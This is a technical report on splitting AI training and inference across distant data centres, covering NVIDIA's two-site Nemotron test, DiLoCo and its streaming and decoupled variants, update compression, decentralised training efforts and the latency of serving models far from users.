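The best evidence that a run can be split over a long, known distance comes from NVIDIA. It trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago. It then did the same with half of the GPUs in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The split cluster ran at more than 96% of the speed of the single-site cluster.

NVIDIA synchronised the two sites in three stages. The chips in each data centre first added up their gradients, leaving each chip with the local total for one slice. The chips then combined these slices with those from the other data centre. Finally, the chips in each data centre shared the finished slices. This way the link between the sites has to carry only one gradient's worth of data in each direction, however many replicas each site holds. NVIDIA's software also split the exchange into chunks and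 sent them while the chips were computing.

A round trip took 21 milliseconds, about twice the time light needs to travel through 1,000 km of fibre and back. Real cables take detours, and the equipment along the way adds some delay. At the same ratio, the delay in Epoch AI's ring would be about 50 milliseconds, which the design could just about tolerate.

The test covers only part of what a frontier run would need. It used less than a thousandth of the GPUs in Epoch AI's design. All of Nemotron's parameters are active for every token, which keeps the gradient small relative to the amount of computation. NVIDIA reports only the speed of training, not the quality of a finished model.

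### Links without a known training run

Microsoft has announced a far larger project. It has built data centres called Fairwater in Wisconsin and near Atlanta and joined them with a dedicated fibre network. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the sites roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) estimates that the Atlanta site alone has 636 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job".

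However, Microsoft doesn't name any model that it or OpenAI has trained across both sites. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) also describes the network as a way to assign different kinds of work to different sites and keep all the GPUs busy. The network would be useful for that even if no single training run ever used both sites.

The network's capacity would be enough for current models. According to *Multicluster training*, Microsoft put it at up to 400 terabits per second in 2025. If all of that were available between two sites, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gradient would take 64 milliseconds to cross, and the gradient of Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model would take nearly three seconds.

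Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) reports capacities of 16 to 48 petabits per second between pairs of regions, three to eight times what Epoch AI's design assumes, but doesn't give the distances. Meta also had to choose different switches for the longer links. When a switch is about to overflow, it signals the sender to pause, but the sender keeps transmitting until the signal arrives, and the switch has to store the data still on their way. On an 800 Gb/s link of 100 km, that can be 100 megabytes, so longer links need switches with more memory.

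Meta is building Prometheus, a one-gigawatt cluster, with this technology, but the cluster is much more compact than the network would allow. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) describes it as a mix of tents, rented halls and ordinary data centres in a single business park in New Albany.

In October 2026 WhiteFiber, a provider of AI computing, began to sell access to two data centres 83 km apart as one cluster (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). The twelve strands of fibre linking the sites carry a total of 136 terabits per second, with a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. Sending DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gradient over the link would take about a fifth of a second. WhiteFiber has published tests of the link, but the launch report mentions no model trained over it.

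### Why power pushes companies to several sites

Microsoft built a second site 1,100 km from the first, even though fast connections are important. It says the availability of land and power has made it necessary to spread the work. WhiteFiber's product is likewise meant for companies that can't get enough power, land or permits in one place.

In the United States, according to Epoch AI, requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities are also wary of building power lines for one huge customer that might go bankrupt or need less power than it ordered. They can more easily find new customers for several smaller supplies in different regions. Even the strongest American transmission lines carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. The chief executive of NextEra, the country's largest utility, said some sites could readily take one gigawatt,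 but five would "take some work".

Companies can avoid part of the wait by generating their own power from gas. Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than a gigawatt of its own gas power, and the generators can also cause delays. Epoch AI found from satellite and drone images that twelve of Meta's tents at Prometheus looked finished in August 2026 but were not yet connected to their gas plants.

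A developer with several sites can also use power that is occasionally unavailable. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the American grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centres if they cut their consumption for 22 hours a year. During those hours, a developer could give the affected site a smaller share of each training batch and the other sites a larger share.

### Why one campus is still easier

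Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to prefer a single campus as long as they can get the power for it. Each long-distance link adds a possible point of failure and makes it harder to save the model's state and schedule the work. Each site needs its own permits and skilled workers, and a cable that crosses several states needs permits too. A single campus is also safer if training methods change, because it can run any kind of training, while distant sites can run only the kinds that need little communication. Epoch AI expects single sites to reach up to about a gigawatt, and clusters of more than 10 gigawatts to be split across several sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

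Campuses have already grown past one gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's New Carlisle site at 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment and projects that Fairwater Wisconsin will reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

That may be fast enough to keep even the largest training runs on one campus. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest run could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years. Meta's planned Hyperion site should have 3.7 million at the start of 2028. But companies also use these sites to serve users and run experiments, and some sites have several tenants. A developer might find it easier to use parts of three sites than to clear one completely.

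### How small could the sites be?

Epoch AI also considered dividing the run among more than a thousand sites. It saw little benefit in very small data centres, "except perhaps for concealing them", an exception that is important for anyone trying to monitor training.

Synchronising at every step makes such a run very difficult. In a ring, each site has to pass on the whole gradient, even if it does little of the computing. Two links of 6 petabits per second would use the entire network capacity of about 420 racks, which need some 80 megawatts. If a thousand sites shared the 10 gigawatts equally, each would have 51 racks and about an eighth of the network capacity it needs. Other patterns of exchange, or separate equipment for adding up gradients, could lower the minimum size of a site, but every site would still need the fibre and switches.

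The smallest of the 23 sites in the actual design would have about 280,000 H100-equivalents, more than any data centre in Epoch AI's records had in May 2025.

Such a run also needs one organisation in charge, to reserve all the sites for the same months and control the private fibre between them. Google's system directs all the chips from a single program, which drops groups of chips that fail and repeats any step that looks wrong. The buildings and chips may belong to other companies. At Fairwater Atlanta, QTS built the data centre, Microsoft owns the chips and OpenAI is probably one of the users. With ordinary synchronous training, a run of this size therefore stays in a few very large sites under one company's control. Spreading it across more, smaller sites would require a method that synchronises less often, such as Decoupled DiLoCo.

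## Can a model be trained over slow links?

Synchronising sites every hundred steps instead of every step would cut traffic to a hundredth. Between synchronisations, however, the sites' copies of the model diverge, and the developer has to merge them. Most methods for doing this build on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023.

### The DiLoCo algorithm

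Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, put one training loop inside another. The inner loop is ordinary training at each site, and the outer loop merges the results. With k sites and shared parameters θ, one round goes like this:

1. Each site copies the shared parameters θ.
2. Each site trains its copy for H steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others. Site i ends up with the parameters θᵢ.
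3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ
4. The sites average these changes: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k
5. An outer optimiser applies the average to θ, and the next round starts from the result.

The inner loop uses AdamW, and each site keeps AdamW's running averages to itself, so only the parameter changes travel. The outer optimiser is a standard method called Nesterov momentum:

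m_new = μ × m + Δ

θ_new = θ − η × (Δ + μ × m_new)

Here m is a running total of past changes, μ is the share of it that carries over from one round to the next, and η sets the size of the outer step. If μ is 0 and η is 1, the formula averages the sites' parameters, which is an older method called federated averaging. That method did poorly in the DiLoCo experiments. Momentum helps because it keeps the parameters moving in directions that have persisted over several rounds.

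With H = 1 and the simplest optimiser in the inner loop, DiLoCo is the same as ordinary data parallelism. With a larger H, the two differ because data parallelism combines gradients that all replicas compute at the same parameter values, whereas Δ combines the parameter changes that the sites make over H steps from a shared starting point. Δ is generally not the gradient of any function, so only experiments can show how well the method works.

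Douillard and colleagues tested it on models with 60 million to 400 million parameters. For the main experiment, they trained a model with 150 million parameters in the usual way for 24,000 steps. Eight workers, each representing a site, then continued for 64,000 steps and synchronised every 500 steps, only 128 times in total. The finished model had a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same data and computation. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

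That comparison favours DiLoCo, because the ordinary run used a batch eight times as large, and a model learns less from each token when batches are very large. An ordinary run with the smaller batch and eight times as many steps reached 14.72, but took eight times as long.

Having the workers synchronise every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. It also made little difference whether each worker received a random sample of the text or a group of similar texts.

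### Training while the data travel

In the original DiLoCo, the link between sites is idle for hundreds of steps, and then all the chips wait while the sites send the whole parameter change at once. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) removed most of this waiting in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*.

Their version divides the model into fragments of three layers and exchanges each one on its own schedule. With two fragments and H = 100, for instance, the sites would exchange the first at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250. A model with 24 layers has eight fragments, so the peak load on the link falls to an eighth.

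The sites also go on training while a fragment is in transit. By the time the merged fragment arrives, the local one has moved on, so each site mixes the two:

fragment = α × local version + (1 − α) × merged version

With α = 0.5, the site takes the plain average. In tests on a model with 500 million parameters, a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss (the prediction error that training tries to reduce) by less than 0.2%. Douillard and colleagues advise limiting the delay to five steps, because longer delays save little time.

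Finally, before sending each number, the sites round it to four bits, one for the sign and three for the rough size. The receiver still adds the numbers at 32-bit precision.

The largest test of all three changes together trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens, using two replicas that synchronised every 100 steps. The model's loss was 2.45, the same as with ordinary training. The replicas exchanged 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. Douillard and colleagues estimate that the run would take under 9 hours over a 1 Gb/s link, compared with 1,097 hours for ordinary training and nearly 7 hours with an infinitely fast link.

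The parts of the method seem to depend on each other. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tried the overlap without the fragments on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training collapsed after about 900 steps, and after about 500 with the settings from the Streaming DiLoCo paper. Merging a whole model that is out of date disturbs training far more than merging a few out-of-date layers.

### What a 25 Gb/s link can carry

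DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and takes about 20 seconds per training step. With these savings, its parameter change would be 2.7 trillion bits at four bits per parameter, which a 25 Gb/s link carries in 107 seconds. Returning the merged result would take another 107 seconds if it is also sent at four bits per parameter. The sites would compute for 100 steps, or about 33 minutes, between exchanges, so the chips would be computing 90% of the time even if they all stopped during each exchange.

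With Streaming DiLoCo, training would hardly have to stop. DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers would be split into about 20 fragments, and each fragment would take roughly five seconds to transfer in each direction. Both transfers together would fit into a single training step.

The table gives the total transfer time for DeepSeek-V3's 235,000 steps under ordinary synchronisation and under DiLoCo. The computation took less than two months.

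| Connection for each site | 32-bit gradients, every step | 4-bit changes, every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Home upload, 60 Mb/s | About 5,000 years | Nearly 7 years |
| Business line, 10 Gb/s | 32 years | 15 days |
| 25 Gb/s | 13 years | 6 days |
| 400 Gb/s | Nearly 10 months | 9 hours |

A good business connection is therefore enough for a model of this size, but a home connection is still far too slow. Distance hardly matters, because light takes only 72 milliseconds to travel 9,000 miles (14,500 km) in fibre, which is negligible compared with half an hour of computing. In November 2026 Core Automation carried out a training run over that distance at 25 Gb/s.

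The example depends on the speed of the sites, however. DeepSeek used only 2,048 chips. With ten times as many chips and the same batch size, 100 steps would take little more than three minutes, less than the exchange. The bandwidth that the sites need is roughly

bandwidth ≈ 2 × parameters × bits per parameter / (H × time per step)

so it rises in proportion to computing speed. For Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites, with 72 trillion parameters and steps of 4.8 seconds, the formula gives 1.2 terabits per second. That is far beyond a business connection, but it is a fortieth of what one pair of dedicated fibres can carry. Ordinary synchronisation needed 120 pairs.

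Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated the same DeepSeek model with the original version of DiLoCo. For the chips to spend half their time computing, ordinary training needed links of 324 Gb/s, and DiLoCo with 100 local steps needed 4.3 Gb/s. For the chips to spend 95% of their time computing, the two methods needed 687 and 72 Gb/s. The last few per cent require much more bandwidth because the original version makes the chips wait during communication, a problem that Streaming DiLoCo addresses.

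### Sending fewer bits

One can compress an update by rounding its numbers or by sending only some of them, usually the largest. Both methods lose information. If a parameter's change is small in every update, it could be rounded down to zero each time, and the parameter would never move.

Error feedback prevents this. The site stores whatever it failed to send and adds it to the next update:

sent = compress(change + leftover)

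new leftover = change + leftover − sent

Suppose a parameter changes by 0.3 in every round and the site can send only whole numbers. Without error feedback, it would send zero every round. Error feedback makes it send a 1 in about three rounds out of ten, so the changes it sends add up to the right total. Epoch AI lists several methods that combine these techniques, including SparseLoCo, which adds rounding and the selection of large values to DiLoCo.

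In the Streaming DiLoCo experiments, rounding numbers from 32 bits to four did no measurable harm, while leaving numbers out made the model clearly worse, especially when they were chosen at random. Sending only the largest values also saves less traffic than it appears to, because the site has to tell the receiver which values it sent. That takes at least 0.8 bits for every parameter in the model. Epoch AI calculates that going from eight bits to four and sending only a quarter of the values would cut traffic eightfold, but the added information reduces the saving to about 4.4-fold.

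How far rounding can go in a long training run is less certain. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated four sites that exchange updates with a hub over long-distance fibre. On a tiny network with 22,000 parameters, five bits per number were enough to keep the loss within 1% of its value with a perfect link. With four bits, it was 1.8% worse. Sending five bits instead of 16 tripled the number of updates a 1,000 km link could carry. The sites could also miss 2% of the rounds with little effect on training, whereas telecoms engineers normally design such links to work 99.999% of the time.

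The simulation also showed two ways training can go wrong. Each group of 32 numbers shares one scale factor to save space, and when Reddy trained a language model with 70 million parameters, an error rate of one in a million bits in these factors ended the run. The hub's and sites' copies of the model can also drift apart gradually if the hub applies the exact update while the sites apply a rounded one. On the tiny network, this drift increased the penalty for using four bits from 1.8% after 40 rounds to 86% after 640. The penalty disappeared when the hub applied the same rounded update as the sites.

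These results all come from simulation, and the language model was far from fully trained when the test ended. One bit per number was enough for it, but the same one-bit code failed on the tiny network, which Reddy had trained to the end. The study therefore doesn't show how many bits a large model needs late in training.

### What each site has to hold

Every site in a DiLoCo run needs a complete copy of the model, the shared parameters from the last exchange, and the outer optimiser's running total. The last two add two-thirds to the memory that ordinary training uses for parameters and running averages. For DeepSeek-V3, at four bytes per number, they add about 5.4 terabytes to about 8. Sites can keep this extra data in cheaper, slower memory and load one fragment at a time. Douillard and colleagues calculate that, for a model with 100 billion parameters, this reduces the extra load on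 the chips' own memory to 2%.

Needing a full copy of the model at each site is still a problem for anyone who wants to use gaming PCs or single servers. The alternative is pipeline parallelism, which divides the layers between sites but sends intermediate results over the slow link for every token. For DeepSeek-V3, a whole batch of these results comes to about 0.9 terabytes at each boundary between sites. Sending that over a 25 Gb/s link would take nearly five minutes for every 20-second training step.

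Pluralis Research, a company working on decentralised training, compresses these results up to a hundredfold by restricting them to a small set of possible directions. With hundredfold compression, the transfer would take about three seconds. According to Epoch AI, Pluralis has trained an 8-billion-parameter model in this way, and a 7.5-billion-parameter model on volunteers' computers. Larger models are easier to train over slow links in one respect, because doubling a layer's width doubles the size of the intermediate results but quadruples the computation, which leaves more time to send each number.

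### What quality costs

DiLoCo gets worse as the number of sites grows. Charles and colleagues measured this with models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter and synchronised every 30 steps. They tuned the batch size and learning rates separately for each method, which made the test much fairer than the original. They then used the results to predict good settings for models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. The table gives the difference in loss from ordinary training, so positive numbers mean DiLoCo did worse.

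| Model size | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.2% | Not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

DiLoCo slightly outperformed ordinary training even with a single replica, which has no others to synchronise with, so the benefit must come from the outer optimiser's momentum. With two replicas, DiLoCo was still slightly better for models with 2.4 billion parameters or more. With four or eight, the harm from the replicas drifting apart outweighed the benefit at every size tested.

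The penalty shrinks as models grow, at least up to 2.4 billion parameters. The evidence is weaker beyond that size. With four replicas, the penalty was about the same at 10 billion parameters as at 2.4 billion, although Charles and colleagues did not tune the two largest models individually.

Loss falls so slowly with scale that even these small percentage differences take substantial extra computation to make up. In these experiments, the loss of ordinary training was proportional to the number of parameters to the power of −0.095. The data grew in proportion to the model, so computation rose with the square of the model's size. To make up for a loss 1.1% too high, a developer would need a model about 12% larger and hence about 25% more computation. By the same calculation, making up the difference for the smallest model would take more than twice the computation.

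Epoch AI reads the results more pessimistically and says that a developer would need 1.5 times as much computation to get the same result with eight replicas as with one. Part of the difference is that Epoch AI compares against DiLoCo with one replica, which is better than ordinary training. If the computation needed grows by a factor of 1.5 with every eightfold increase in sites, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much as a single one.

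That extrapolation goes far beyond eight replicas. Split among 10,000 sites, DeepSeek-V3's batch of 15,360 texts would give each site only one or two per step. DiLoCo works well with larger batches than ordinary training, but in the formula Charles and colleagues fitted, the best batch size only doubles when the number of replicas rises eightfold, so each site's share still shrinks to a quarter.

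Two other results are more encouraging for large models. Longer gaps between exchanges did less harm as models grew. The pattern also held when Charles and colleagues trained models on up to 16 times as much data, which is closer to what developers do.

A rich company might not want DiLoCo even where it works, because making up for the lower quality takes more computation. On Epoch AI's reading, training across 23 sites would need about 1.8 times as much computation as training at one. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, the fibre network, including transceivers, adds less than 2% to the cost of the buildings and racks. That is far cheaper than buying 80% more chips, and it would still be cheaper if DiLoCo needed only 5% more computation. DiLoCo is attractive mainly to developers who can't get such a network or want to do without one.

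### Keeping going when a site fails

Large companies have another reason to be interested in DiLoCo, which is that a newer version can keep training when one site breaks. In both versions described so far, the sites wait for each other at every exchange, so one broken site stops them all. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, removes the need to wait.

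Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own pace and regularly reports how many steps and tokens it has processed. A central program, the syncer, handles one fragment of the model at a time. It waits until a minimum number of learners have reported, and a little longer if that won't delay any learner. It then fetches the fragment from those learners, merges the versions and sends out the result. The learners keep training throughout and replace their own copy of the fragment when the merged one arrives. A learner that has failed misses some rounds and catches up later.

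Because the learners run at different speeds, the syncer gives each one a weight:

weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed / steps taken)

If two learners take the same number of steps but one processes half as many tokens, that one gets a quarter of the other's weight, because it has trained on less data and used smaller batches.

Google tested the method by simulating failures. It assumed each chip fails once a year, about three times as often as Meta's figures for 100,000 GPUs imply. With 2.4 million chips, that means a failure every 13 seconds. The table shows the share of chip time spent on useful work. "One learner" is ordinary training that drops failed groups of chips and continues, as Google did for Gemini 2.5.

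| Chips | One learner | 8 learners | 16 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 69% | 94% | 96% |
| 2.4 million | 40% | 80% | 86% |

Whether this is worth the loss of quality depends on the size of the cluster. If eight learners need 25% to 50% more computation, as the results for DiLoCo suggest, then a gain from 88% to 98% doesn't make up for it, but a doubling from 40% to 80% does. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that its models, including those with separate experts, performed about as well as ordinarily trained ones, and that later training stages worked normally. The real experiments used thousands of chips, with batches shrunk to mimic the failures of a much larger cluster.

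Google has also used Decoupled DiLoCo to train across several regions of the United States. The method doesn't require distance, so a company could use it inside one campus just to cope with failures. The same software would then run across several campuses with modest links between them.

### Training over the ordinary internet

Google controls all the chips in its experiments. Several smaller organisations have tried to train models on chips that belong to many owners.

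The best-documented example of training over slow links is INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's 10-billion-parameter model. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect trained it on 1 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10²² FLOP. The contributors used DiLoCo with 100 local steps and rounded the updates to eight bits. Each round took about 38 minutes of computing and seven minutes of synchronising, so the chips were computing 84% of the time. At eight bits per parameter, an update is 80 billion bits, so the exchange ran at a few hundred megabits per second. That is several times the speed of a home upload but only a few per cent of a 10 Gb/s business line.

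Epoch AI estimates from published test results that INTELLECT-1 is about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model that came out around the same time and was trained with a similar amount of computation. This suggests training over the internet didn't waste much computation, though the comparison is rough because the models differ in size and purpose.

INTELLECT-1 used only the simplest techniques. Epoch AI thinks that sending a quarter of the values, as four-bit numbers, would allow a model eight times as large to be trained over the same links. A larger model also needs more data, so training it would take about 64 times as much computation. Training while the sites exchange updates might allow another fourfold increase. The figure of 64 is probably too high, because it ignores the extra data needed to identify which values were sent. If that reduces the saving in data sent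 from eightfold to 4.4-fold, the figure would be about 20.

Covenant AI has since used a similar combination to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. The run used SparseLoCo on the company's Templar network and took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. The other large projects are Pluralis's 8-billion-parameter model and Nous Research's 40-billion-parameter model, Consilience. Prime Intellect's later INTELLECT-2 used the internet for reinforcement learning, which has different requirements.

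### The gap to the largest runs

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised pretraining runs had used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than the largest runs of the big companies. But the computation used in decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

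Covenant-72B falls within the range that Epoch AI had already given, so it doesn't continue the trend of 20-fold annual growth. That trend would have led to a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4's, and Covenant-72B used about a thousandth as much computation, so the gap is roughly what it was a year earlier.

Epoch AI doubts that bandwidth will be the obstacle. Gathering enough chips is harder. The largest active network it found, Templar, was delivering about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, while Microsoft's site near Atlanta could deliver about 300 times as much. At Templar's speed, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take nearly 18 years.

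The world has enough chips for decentralised training. Even the largest data centres hold only a few per cent of the total, and many chips elsewhere are idle some of the time. To estimate how many chips a decentralised project could attract, Epoch AI looked at two precedents. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that rate, a 100-day training run would use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to GPT-4. The Bitcoin network, which pays its participants, runs on equipment worth some $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI site of about a gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

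Epoch AI concludes from these precedents that decentralised networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold, and that with longer runs, training computation could grow 50-fold to 5,000-fold. It says this leaves room for three to six more years of growth at the current rate. But at its own figure of 20-fold a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years.

A volunteer network the size of Folding@home would fall well short of the computing power used in today's largest training runs. Building a network as large as Bitcoin's would require a way to pay thousands of owners more than they could earn by renting out their chips for other work. The big AI companies have little reason to fund this, since they can build data centres that train more efficiently. Epoch AI therefore expects decentralised training to remain limited to smaller organisations and not to reach the frontier this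 decade.

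## Why can inference be spread out, and how close to users must it be?

Copies of a model that serve different users don't need to exchange data, so they can run in the same hall or on different continents. The only large transfer is the parameter file, which each site needs once. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and AMD (2026) gives its file size as about 1.56 terabytes. A 10 Gb/s business line can deliver that in about 21 minutes. After that, the site only receives requests and sends answers.

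The sites do need a way to share out requests. *Dissecting the Carbon-SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (2026) models one. A scheduler in each region receives regular reports on all the data centres and chooses one for each request. A second scheduler, inside that data centre, chooses a server, and the server assigns the request to the queue for one of its identical copies of the model. A new site gives the regional schedulers one more place to send requests, and if a site fails, only its own capacity is lost.

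However, extra sites do not always add capacity efficiently, because a replica needs many users at once to make good use of each read of its parameters. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model with 1 trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the rack gains from additional users up to about 870 at once. By Epoch AI's formula, it then produces six times as many tokens per second as with 100 users. An operator who scatters racks among many towns therefore wastes much of their capacity unless each town has enough users.

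### The smallest practical unit

Each replica has to hold all the parameters in fast memory. By Epoch AI's figures, a GB200 chip has about 186 gigabytes, so a group of eight has 1.49 terabytes, slightly too little for Kimi K3. Eight of the newer GB300 chips have 2.3 terabytes. The model takes up two-thirds of that, leaving the rest for users' conversations and intermediate results.

*Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, gives the same limits. It says the model barely fits on one server with eight B300 chips and needs at least 16 chips of the previous generation. AMD got it running on eight of its own MI355X chips.

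These are minimums for running the model at all. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide for operators, recommends several servers "for real production traffic". NVIDIA offers set-ups with 16 GB300 or 48 GB200 chips. According to the cloud provider Hyperstack, Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips with fast links between them.

Larger groups of chips run Kimi K3 more efficiently because each token goes to only 16 of the 896 experts in a layer. If 870 users each generate one token, an expert receives about 16 tokens on average, but with 100 users it receives fewer than two, and the chips spend their time reading parameters that they hardly use. Serving more users at once solves this, but storing their conversations takes more memory and therefore more chips. Expert parallelism also divides the experts among the chips, so each chip in a large group has only a few to store and read.

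vLLM reports that dividing every layer of a model among a few chips gives each user a faster answer but leaves less memory for conversations. Spreading the model's experts over many chips serves more users, but the network between the chips can then limit how fast each answer appears.

A serving site can still be far smaller than a training site. A site with sixteen GB200 chips has about 40 H100-equivalents and draws roughly 30 kilowatts, excluding cooling. The smallest site in Epoch AI's design for a 10-gigawatt training run had about 280,000 H100-equivalents.

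### Why a replica has to stay in one place

The chips that run one replica depend on each other as closely as chips in training do. In DeepSeek-V3, each token's data make 58 round trips to the experts, one after another. If the experts were 100 km away, the trips would add 58 milliseconds per token, so a user would get at most 17 tokens per second. At 3,000 km, each token would take nearly two seconds.

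Pipeline parallelism needs far fewer trips, and PETALS, a system for running large models on scattered servers, uses it for inference. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) uses a modified version of PETALS to test which server should hold which layers and what route each request should take. But the data for each token must still pass through all the servers before the next token can start. With four sites and 10 milliseconds from each to the next, that takes 40 milliseconds, which limits a user to 25 tokens per second even if the chips need no time. This may suit people who have only small GPUs, but a company that can afford a full server has little reason to split a model across sites.

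### Prompts and conversations

Replicas are independent of each other, but each message in a conversation builds on the KV cache of the messages before it.

This matters more now that AI agents send much of the traffic. For its *AgentX* study (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis recorded 393 of its own sessions with the coding agent Claude Code and replayed the pattern of requests on other models. A session can have tens or hundreds of turns, and each turn repeats nearly everything that came before. In the tests with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and only 413 of output.

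At Kimi K2.6's rate of 35 kilobytes per token, the cache for 88,000 tokens takes up 3.1 gigabytes. Moving it takes 2.5 seconds over a 10 Gb/s line, or 0.06 seconds over a 400 Gb/s link. Routers therefore try to send each message to the chips that already hold its cache. In one of SemiAnalysis's tests, four chips each kept a separate cache and conversations were often sent to the wrong chip, so only 29% of the earlier text could be reused, although 96% was reusable in principle. Keeping a session in one place doesn't fully solve the problem, because memory runs out. In a simulation for *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), the cache was still gone for 7.6% of turns.

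Many operators also use separate groups of chips for prefill and generation, so that each group can have the hardware and settings that suit it. But the whole cache then has to move from one group to the other before the answer can continue. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot and Tsinghua University, calculates the bandwidth this takes:

bandwidth = (number of prefill chips / chips per replica) × cache produced per second by each replica

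MiniMax-M2.5, a conventional model, produces about 60 gigabits of cache per second on eight H200 chips when prompts are 32,000 tokens long. A prefill cluster of 512 such chips would need 3.8 terabits per second of bandwidth to send its cache to the decode chips, so the two groups normally share one data centre's internal network.

Newer models need much less bandwidth. In Ring-2.5-1T, seven out of eight layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of a cache that grows with the text. Running this model, the same cluster would need about 170 gigabits per second, which an ordinary long-distance line can carry. Kimi K3 also has many layers of this kind.

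The Moonshot and Tsinghua researchers tested the idea on an internal model with 1 trillion parameters. Long prompts went to a separate cluster with faster chips, which sent the finished cache back over ordinary Ethernet, while short prompts stayed on the original cluster. The system handled 54% more traffic than one with the same type of chip throughout. Much of that gain came from more expensive hardware, and at equal cost it was about 15%. Two data centres can therefore share the work on a single answer if the prompt is long enough to justify the transfer.

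### How much delay does distance add?

A signal takes 5 microseconds to travel one kilometre of fibre, so a server 3,000 km away adds a round-trip delay of 30 milliseconds. This delay occurs once per answer, not once per token, because the server sends tokens continuously without waiting for a reply.

vLLM measured how fast Kimi K3 answers a single user on 16 GB300 chips. It generated 118 tokens per second in the ordinary way and 370 with speculative decoding. In that method, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model accepted about 4.7 tokens per pass for code and 2.6 for creative writing. On a busy system each user gets fewer tokens per second, and Epoch AI assumes that users expect at least 35.

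The table compares the network delay with the time it takes to generate the answer.

| Request | Time to generate | Added by 3,000 km | Added by 10,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens at 35 per second | 29 s | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 tokens at 118 per second | 8.5 s | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 tokens at 370 per second | 2.7 s | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| 413 tokens at 370 per second, a typical agent's turn | 1.1 s | 2.7% | 9% |
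| 10 tokens at 370 per second | 0.03 s | 111% | 370% |

Over real cables these delays can be twice as long, and opening a new connection takes more round trips. Users would still hardly notice the difference for most answers. Prefill and queues usually add more delay. According to Quilici and colleagues, 90% of requests to a typical system for agents get their first token within 0.2 to 5 seconds, depending on the operator.

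Measurements on Amazon's cloud show how much queues can matter. Martin and Dogar (2026), in *WANSpec*, sent very short prompts to Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, from seven of Amazon's regions to six, 40 times every 15 minutes for three days. They did this in August 2025 and again in January 2026, collecting more than 900,000 measurements of the time to the first token. The typical delay was shortest when the server was in the same region as the sender. But from London, Virginia and Oregon, the delay that only 5% of requests exceeded was shortest when the requests went to another continent.

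The time to open a connection stayed steady, so the network was probably not the cause. In London, typical delays also rose during the local daytime. Martin and Dogar conclude that the requests were most likely waiting for busy GPUs, though they could not see inside Amazon's system. The prompts were so short that prefill took almost no time. With long prompts, distance would matter even less.

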